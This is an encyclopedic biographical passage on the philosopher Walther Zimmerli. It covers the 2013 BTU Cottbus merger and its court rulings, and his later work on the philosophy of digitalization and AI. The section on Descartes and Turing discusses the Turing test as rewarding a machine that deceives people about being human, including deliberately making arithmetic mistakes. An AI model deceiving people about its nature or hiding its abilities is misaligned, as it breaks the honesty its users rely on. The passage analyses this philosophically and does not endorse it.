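On 16 January 2013, BTU Cottbus (2013) released an open letter from 70 of its professors to the state's premier and members of parliament. Zimmerli did not sign it. The professors accused the Lusatia commission of serious errors. For instance, it had criticised BTU's research without mentioning the aircraft engine work funded by Rolls-Royce, which employed about 20 doctoral students. They also questioned the commission's independence, because its chairman headed the state's higher education council, which had called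 for a new structure in Lusatia before the commission existed.

The professors reasonably objected that duplicate courses had been the main reason for reform, yet the ministry now presented teaching practical and theoretical versions of the same subject under one roof as an advantage. A defender of the bill could answer that one management can coordinate two versions of a degree better than two rival institutions can. But the government had not yet said which courses or how many professorships the new university would have. The professors asked parliament to have a neutral body such as the Science Council evaluate both institutions first.

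Parliament, where the governing parties held 55 of the 88 seats, passed the law on 23 January 2013. Opponents began collecting signatures for a referendum in April. BTU, two of its faculties and several professors went to court.

Zimmerli's regular term ended on 14 May 2013. According to Niederlausitz Aktuell (2013), the science ministry, his opponent in the dispute, asked him to stay on until 30 June. That month he still hoped that the constitutional courts would suspend the law. On 27 June the Federal Constitutional Court refused the faculties' request to suspend it, and the new BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg opened on 1 July. The merger abolished Zimmerli's office but did not cut his presidency short. He moved to Berlin.

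### What the courts decided

The main ruling came two years later. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the establishment of the Brandenburg Technical University Cottbus-Senftenberg* (2015), the constitution's guarantee of academic freedom does not give any particular institution a right to exist. The state must provide universities in which academics can work freely, and parliament may decide how to organise them. The judges did not assess whether the merger was sensible. They also held that faculties have no special right to a hearing before parliament merges them, and noted that the public and both institutions had already discussed the plan extensively.

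The judges did fault how the state had run the new university at first. The ministry had appointed a founding commissioner and given him his powers through its own temporary statute, although parliament should have set the essential rules itself. For five months academics had no say. A founding senate met from November 2013, but it had little influence until a founding president took over in July 2014. The university made lasting decisions during these months. BTU News (2014) reported that it negotiated its five-year contract with the state in the commissioner's first 25 weeks. The judges pointed out that both institutions already had elected bodies, which parliament could have told to carry out the merger, and that protest against a policy was no reason to bypass them.

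Brandenburg's constitutional court followed on 25 May 2016, objecting to two more provisions but leaving the merger in place. One provision let the state fill the post of full-time vice president without an election, and the other let the ministry make decisions itself if the university missed its deadlines. Lothar Knopp (2016), in *Schlussakt in Brandenburg*, counted nine proceedings in all and concluded that the courts had left wide scope for further mergers. Knopp, a law professor at BTU, was on the side that lost on the main point, but his reading fits the rulings, which protect academics' right to take part in running a merged university and give them hardly any means of preventing the merger.

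### After the merger

Kunst had asked the Science Council in May 2012 to evaluate the reorganisation, but it reported only in April 2016, when the new university was almost three years old. By then it was too late to advise on whether to merge, and the Council could only assess how the merger was going. It called the decision to create a single university understandable and praised the staff for agreeing on a development plan in less than a year. It also found a growing sense of common purpose, which counts against the forecast of endless quarrels, at least for the early years.

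The council still judged that the merger had only just begun and would need ten years. The university planned to offer both practical and theoretical degrees, with modules that let students switch between them. The council found this plausible but expensive, and possibly confusing for applicants. It considered the research themes too broad. It also warned that professors from the old Hochschule Lausitz might come to have lower status than their colleagues, and that they could no longer apply to funding programmes reserved for universities of applied sciences. The merger's opponents at BTU had raised several of these problems in 2012. The council's remarks also lend some support to their warning about costs, but they include no comparison with the cost of keeping two institutions.

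Student numbers fell, as the critics had feared. In December 2012 BTU's spokesperson had put the two institutions' combined enrolment at 10,000. In its reply to a parliamentary question, *Entwicklung der Zahl der Studienanfängerinnen und -anfänger an der BTU Cottbus-Senftenberg*, Brandenburg's state government acknowledged a noticeable decline since 2012 and attributed it largely to demography. Demography probably explains part of the decline, and the unusually large intake of 2012 makes the starting point look high. Enrolment recovered late, growing by almost 1,000 students in the two years to winter 2025/26, according to the ministry's announcement *Brandenburgs Hochschulen legen gegen den Trend zu*. The preliminary count in Statistik Berlin-Brandenburg's *Statistischer Bericht B III 8* (2025) is 7,549, about a quarter below the 2012 total and only some 600 more than BTU had on its own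 in Zimmerli's last winter.

About half of these students, 3,892, appear to be foreign nationals. The university gives a lower figure of 3,400 international students, but both figures are around three times BTU's in 2012. Zimmerli's policy of recruiting abroad has therefore mattered more to the merged university than to the BTU he led. Later enrolment gives less support to his claim that BTU had escaped the demographic decline. The merged university now has fewer domestic students than the roughly 5,600 at the old BTU in 2012, even though it also took in those of Hochschule Lausitz.

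The prediction that research would decline looks wrong if judged by funding. Michael Hübner (2026), the university's vice president for research, reports €65 million in third-party funding for 2025 in *BTU Facts and Figures*. That is two and a half times the old BTU's €26 million, though it includes the applied side's funding, and prices have risen since. Hübner also lists several large projects that depend on a 2020 federal law to support coal regions. Much of the increase may be due to that law, which nobody in the 2012 dispute could have counted on.

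Membership in the DFG had been Zimmerli's goal, and under the government's bill, the new university was to seek it quickly. But *Mitglieder der Deutschen Forschungsgemeinschaft*, the DFG's list of members from November 2023, is arranged by town and has no entry for Cottbus.

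## Humboldt University, research fellowships and work on artificial intelligence, since 2013

After leaving Cottbus in 2013, Zimmerli became an endowed professor at the Graduate School of Humboldt University in Berlin. The subject of the post was "Mind and Technology", according to *Walther Zimmerli*, his member entry at the World Academy of Art and Science. In 2016 Humboldt made him an honorary professor, a title that German universities give to people who teach there without holding a regular chair. Since 2017 he has worked mainly as a guest of research institutes.

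Zimmerli spent 2017/18 as a senior fellow at the Collegium Helveticum in Zurich, which the University of Zurich, ETH Zurich and the Zurich University of the Arts run jointly. According to the Collegium's *Fellowperiode 2016–2020 Digital Societies* (2021), its core was seven professors from the three institutions, who spent a fifth of their working time on the shared theme of digital societies. Zimmerli came from outside these institutions, through a European fellowship programme. By his own account, his work on a philosophy of digitalization began during this stay. In 2019 he was a visiting fellow at the Institute for Human Sciences (IWM) in Vienna.

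In February 2020 Zimmerli joined the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative with a practical project, a concept for what he called a "virtual university of the second order". Within weeks, the pandemic forced universities to go online without such a concept, and he could neither present the project nor hold the meetings he had planned with other universities. In his report for the initiative's *Former Fellows*, he admitted that if the fellowship had ended in 2020 as planned, he would have had little to show for the project beyond one online column. The initiative extended his fellowship by a year. A workshop on the virtual university after Covid took place in Zurich in September 2021, at the third attempt, with about 50 participants.

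He says this fellowship ended in October 2021. *Prof. Dr. Walther Ch. Zimmerli*, a CV from the University of Bonn's Center for Science and Thought, gives 2022, perhaps because he remained involved in the initiative's work. He then spent May to July 2022 at FRIAS in Freiburg and January to April 2024 in Bonn, as visiting professor for "AI in the Human Context".

Later in 2024 the Technical University of Munich (TUM) appointed him Philosopher in Residence at its Institute for Advanced Study. TUM had created the fellowship to give philosophers more influence on technical innovation. The institute now lists him as an alumnus. According to the institute, he also sits on the executive committee of the Inter-University Centre in Dubrovnik and is president of the German Startup Cup.

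### Implicit philosophy

Apart from the virtual university, Zimmerli used these stays for one project, a philosophy of digitalization. In *Deus Malignus*, his chapter in Göcke and Rosenthal-von der Pütten's *Artificial intelligence* (2020), he defined digitalization as the representation of the whole world by symbols, in series of "discrete binary states". In his view, this reduces many kinds of meaning to the two-valued syntax of logic. Göcke and Grössl (2021), in *Anthropologie der Digitalisierung*, quote the definition but add that sensors record only what is physically measurable, so digitalization produces a model of the world, and every model leaves something out. Representing "the whole world" is therefore better understood as the aim of digitalization than as its result.

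Zimmerli is more interested in how digitalization affects people's assumptions than in the technical process. He distinguishes the explicit philosophy of canonical texts from an implicit philosophy, which guides people's thoughts and actions "behind their backs". Someone who has never read Descartes may still assume that knowing something means being certain of it. According to his project description at FRIAS, the main question is whether digitalization influences such assumptions, changes them or even abolishes them "experimentally". He has examined Platonism and Cartesianism in this way, and in Freiburg he turned to Kant.

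He set out the first two cases together in *Analog oder digital?* (Zimmerli, 2018), a lecture in Konstanz subtitled "Philosophising after the End of Philosophy". A chapter with the same title followed in 2021 in the volume *Was ist Digitalität?*. Hauck-Thum and Noller explain there that Zimmerli uses "end" to mean only a turn away from Platonism and Cartesianism. They also report his view that analogue and digital are interwoven and not opposites. A digital computer, for instance, runs on continuous voltages that engineers treat as zeros and ones, and listeners hear separate words in a speaker's continuous stream of sound.

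### The three experiments

Plato held that the many things people perceive are imperfect copies of a single form. Implicit Platonism would then be the habit of looking for one original behind many copies and ranking it above them. In the Konstanz lecture, Zimmerli discussed this theme under the heading "unity and plurality" and paired it with the German folk tale of the hare and the hedgehog. The hedgehog wins a race against the hare by posting his wife, who looks exactly like him, at the far end of the field. The hare thinks he sees the same hedgehog at both ends and runs himself to death.

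The tale suggests an argument for why digitalization would be an anti-Platonic experiment. A copy of a digital file matches its source bit for bit, so nobody can tell from the contents which came first, and it doesn't matter. People who handle such files every day lose the habit of asking for the original.

A Platonist could answer that digital files support Plato. The sequence of bits is one abstract pattern with many instances on disks and screens, and it survives the destruction of any of them. Zimmerli's own definition, which reduces many meanings to one syntax, also puts unity ahead of plurality. The experiment is a much stronger argument against the prestige of the first physical copy, such as an original painting or manuscript, than against the idea of a form.

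The anti-Cartesian experiment concerns certainty. Descartes wanted to accept only what no deceiver could make him doubt. Zimmerli thinks digital culture has given up this standard and "rehabilitated" deception.

He was more tentative about Kant, asking whether digitalization is "also an anti-Kantian experiment". Kant distinguished empirical knowledge, which comes from experience, from transcendental conditions, which any experience presupposes. Time is one of these conditions. People do not learn from experience that events follow one another, because they need the order of time to have experiences at all. If digital technology changed how people experience time, a condition that Kant considered transcendental would turn out to depend on the history of technology. This is a plausible reading of Zimmerli's question, since he had already written about Kant and present-day consciousness of time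 in 2018.

The Freiburg project was to follow Kant's four questions: what can I know, what ought I to do, what may I hope, and what is the human being? Zimmerli promised a new way of relating the transcendental and the empirical in epistemology, ethics and aesthetics, although Kant assigned the question about hope to religion, not aesthetics. Zimmerli left open whether the project would also lead to a new anthropology, a theory of what human beings are.

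Strictly speaking, digitalization is not an experiment. An experimenter decides in advance which result would count against the idea under test, but nobody set up digitalization as a test of Plato, and it has no control group. Evidence is also a problem, because a philosopher can quote Descartes but not the assumptions people hold without noticing. To show that such an assumption has changed, Zimmerli would need to observe what people did before and after. In his abstract for a 2019 Munich conference, he started instead from the intuition that "we" sense a dramatic shift in thinking and acting under way. His later project in Munich was partly an attempt to go beyond intuition.

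### Deception, from Descartes to Turing

Zimmerli worked out the argument on deception in Vienna. His title *Deus Malignus*, "malicious God", alludes to a thought experiment in Descartes's *Meditations* of 1641. Descartes resolved to set aside whatever he could doubt, and imagined that a powerful, malicious spirit was deceiving him about everything. One belief survived, because no deceiver could make it false that he existed while he was thinking. He tried to rebuild knowledge from there, relying on a God who does not deceive. In the project description published by the IWM, Zimmerli presents the avoidance of deception as the idea behind all modern Western thinking.

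He contrasted this with the British mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version now known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

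Zimmerli offered what he calls a non-standard reading of the Turing test, in which people could call a machine "thinking" if it could permanently deceive a human observer. Turing thus made successful deception, which Descartes had treated as a threat to knowledge, the criterion for having a mind. Zimmerli then asked what this implies for the worldwide spread of science and technology based on Cartesian principles.

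Much in Turing's paper supports him. The machine takes the place of the player who wins by misleading. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its speed and accuracy would otherwise give it away. A machine that truthfully answered "no" when asked whether it was human would lose at once, however intelligent its other answers were.

The interrogator in Turing's game is deceived only about what kind of thing is answering, and may still be right that it thinks. Turing used typed messages to keep judges from rejecting the machine for being a machine, much as a screen at an orchestral audition keeps the jury from judging players by their looks. If the judges knew which answers came from the machine and simply marked them for quality, a machine with the same command of conversation would do well without deceiving anyone, provided the judges were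 fair. So the game requires deception, but it is meant to detect the ability to converse on any subject.

By requiring a machine to deceive people "permanently", Zimmerli rules out tricks that work only briefly. People are easy to fool for a few minutes, and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found in the 1960s that users credited even his very simple chat program with understanding. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Myths and Criticism of Artificial Intelligence* repeats his warning that a computer may appear intelligent without being so. But the longer a machine has to keep up the pretence, whatever an observer asks, the more it needs a real ability to converse, and the less its success depends on deception.

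His contrast with Descartes is also too sharp. Descartes proposed a language test in the *Discourse on the Method* of 1637. He thought that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. Like Turing, he therefore accepted conversation as the outward sign of a mind, but he expected every machine to fail. In the *Meditations* he sought certainty about his own existence, and neither he nor Turing could be as certain about other minds.

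The way current AI systems work gives better support to Zimmerli's broader thesis. Göcke and Grössl point out that artificial neural networks usually attach a probability to their output, and that people often cannot trace how the output came about. They conclude that such systems cannot add to human knowledge without a risk of deception and manipulation. People who rely on them accept a source that may mislead them and that they cannot fully check. Descartes's method forbids this, so the habit would be anti-Cartesian whatever Turing meant in 1950.

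### "Artificial Intelligence: Hype or Myth?"

Zimmerli gave a public lecture under this title in Bonn on 15 April 2024. A chapter with the subtitle "Philosophical Aspects of an Entrepreneurial Success Story" followed in *Artificial Intelligence, Entrepreneurship and Risk* (2025), edited by Christian H. Hoffmann. The lecture was about the enthusiasm that followed ChatGPT. According to the abstract in Desirable Digitalization's *Lecture archive*, Zimmerli wanted to reveal the mechanism behind AI's "undeniable success stories". He traced a series of hype cycles back to Turing and to what he called the "Dartmouth Conspiracy".

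The name refers to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for the workshop's 1955 proposal, to describe research into making machines use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. "Conspiracy" is presumably a joke with a serious point, since the organisers were applying for money and named the field after what they hoped to achieve.

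The lecture's main step was to compare two explanations of why people keep returning to AI. One is the consultancy Gartner's hype cycle, in which expectations of a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into disappointment and then settle at a realistic level. The other is the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg's philosophy of myth. Blumenberg argued that myths help people cope with a reality they do not control. He thought that a myth has a stable core, which each generation retells in a new form, and that this retelling is never finished.

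Gartner's curve comes to an end, but expectations of AI have collapsed more than once since the 1950s and have returned each time at full strength. An old story about an artificial being with a mind would explain the return better than the curve does, because disappointment with one machine does not discredit the story. Zimmerli also looked at the analogies and metaphors that keep the story alive by letting people describe computers in terms of minds. He contrasted AI with the myths of the "singularity" and of posthumanism, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence and merge with it.

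Zimmerli had called AI a "real myth" in a 2021 essay, *Künstliche Intelligenz und postanaloges Menschsein*, which grew out of a lecture in February 2020. According to its subtitle, the essay covers the origin, development and effect of such a myth. A myth in this sense need not be false, and it is real because it has effects. It attracts researchers and investors, gives them ideas about what to build, and changes how people think of themselves. Some of what they build then works, which makes the myth more believable.

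A simpler explanation for the recurring enthusiasm is that the technology kept improving. Several booms followed a new method or much faster computers, and a myth that is always present cannot explain why a boom starts in a particular year. The two explanations are compatible, since technical progress could explain when the booms started and the myth could explain why hopes were so high. But the myth thesis would be more convincing with a comparison, for example to a technology that advanced as quickly without such a myth.

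The argument sets no limit on what machines can do, so new achievements in AI do not refute it. But the word "hype" in the other half of the title implies that expectations have run ahead of results, so it fits less well as AI systems meet more of those expectations.

### Knowing as making

In Munich, Zimmerli worked with three hosts: Claudia Eckert from computing, Urs Gasser from the social sciences and Michael Zäh from engineering. TUM-IAS's *Philosophy of Technology as Philosophy of Digitalization* describes a plan to test his general hypothesis about implicit philosophy on cases from manufacturing (digital twins), cybersecurity (privacy techniques) and law (smart contracts and intellectual property).

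Only the manufacturing part led to completed case studies in his final report, *Beyond artificial intelligence* (Zimmerli). He presented his ideas at research seminars, and a group of doctoral candidates and other young researchers formed around him and Zäh. In about a dozen meetings they wrote an article, *Knowing as Making*, for submission to a journal. It examines three ways of linking a physical object to a digital counterpart:

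| Digital tool | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Digital model | People enter the data and build the model | Planning how to take apart vehicles at the end of their life |
| Digital shadow | Data flow automatically from the object to its counterpart | Monitoring the energy use of injection moulding machines |
| Digital twin | Data flow both ways, and the counterpart can control the object | Reusing production equipment |

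The group drew on the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico (1668–1744), who held that the true and the made are interchangeable, so people know most securely what they have made themselves. It contrasted this with a tradition from Descartes to Karl Popper that, in their view, put theory above production. The group concluded that knowledge in the three cases came from digital making and not just from observing or representing reality. On this view, engineering is a science in its own right and no longer merely applied natural science. The idea develops the pragmatic theory of knowledge Zimmerli put forward in the 1990s.

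The disassembly case fits Vico's claim best. A planner who builds a model of a car and tries out different sequences learns things that looking at the car could not show. The energy case fits less well. Although people designed and built the moulding machine, engineers need sensors to find out how much energy it is using, and that is a form of observation. Zimmerli writes that the cases can "validate" Vico's claim, but three examples that the group itself chose from one field can only illustrate it.

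Neural networks are a harder case for Vico's principle, because people make them and still often cannot explain how the networks arrive at a result. Making something therefore does not guarantee understanding it, at least when the makers specify a training process and not the finished product. Zimmerli could restrict the principle to things whose makers control each step, but that would exclude much of the AI that his philosophy of digitalization is about.

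He and Gasser also organised a separate event, an international roundtable on imagination. Its title, *Imagination in the Loop*, plays on "human in the loop", the engineering term for having a person supervise an automated process. The participants discussed imagination as something people can train, and AI as a "sparring partner" that might help individuals and institutions think beyond routine. They also asked how imagination can overcome the limits set by institutions and norms. The roundtable produced questions, and plans for two further meetings in Munich and Berlin, but no findings about production engineering.

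A workshop in July 2025 brought philosophers, engineers and education researchers to the institute. According to its programme, TUM-IAS's *Embodied Knowledge* (2025), the workshop included an evening for Zimmerli's 80th birthday, at which the philosopher Markus Gabriel spoke on the philosophy of AI. Zimmerli is one of four editors of the resulting volume. His report lists it as in print for 2026, along with his essay on Leonardo, Francis Bacon and Vico.

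### Risk and regulation

Zimmerli has taken part in discussions of AI risk without becoming known for a position on how to regulate AI. From May 2021 he attended online meetings in Zurich to prepare the workshop "High Risk AI", which the Digital Society Initiative and a research centre of the Chinese technology company Huawei held in January 2022. The European Commission had also used the term "high risk" in April 2021, for the category of AI on which it proposed the strictest requirements short of a ban. The Munich workshop of 2025 included discussion of the use of AI in critical medical decisions and how far people can rely on AI for knowledge. The only publication on AI governance in his Munich report is by Gasser.

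He is more concerned with language and self-understanding. He and Benjamin Rathgeber of the Munich School of Philosophy plan to study which ways of speaking about AI are appropriate. Their example is the word "reasoning", which people apply to AI systems without making clear what they mean. This has some bearing on regulation, since a rule about systems that "reason" or "decide" needs a definition of those words.
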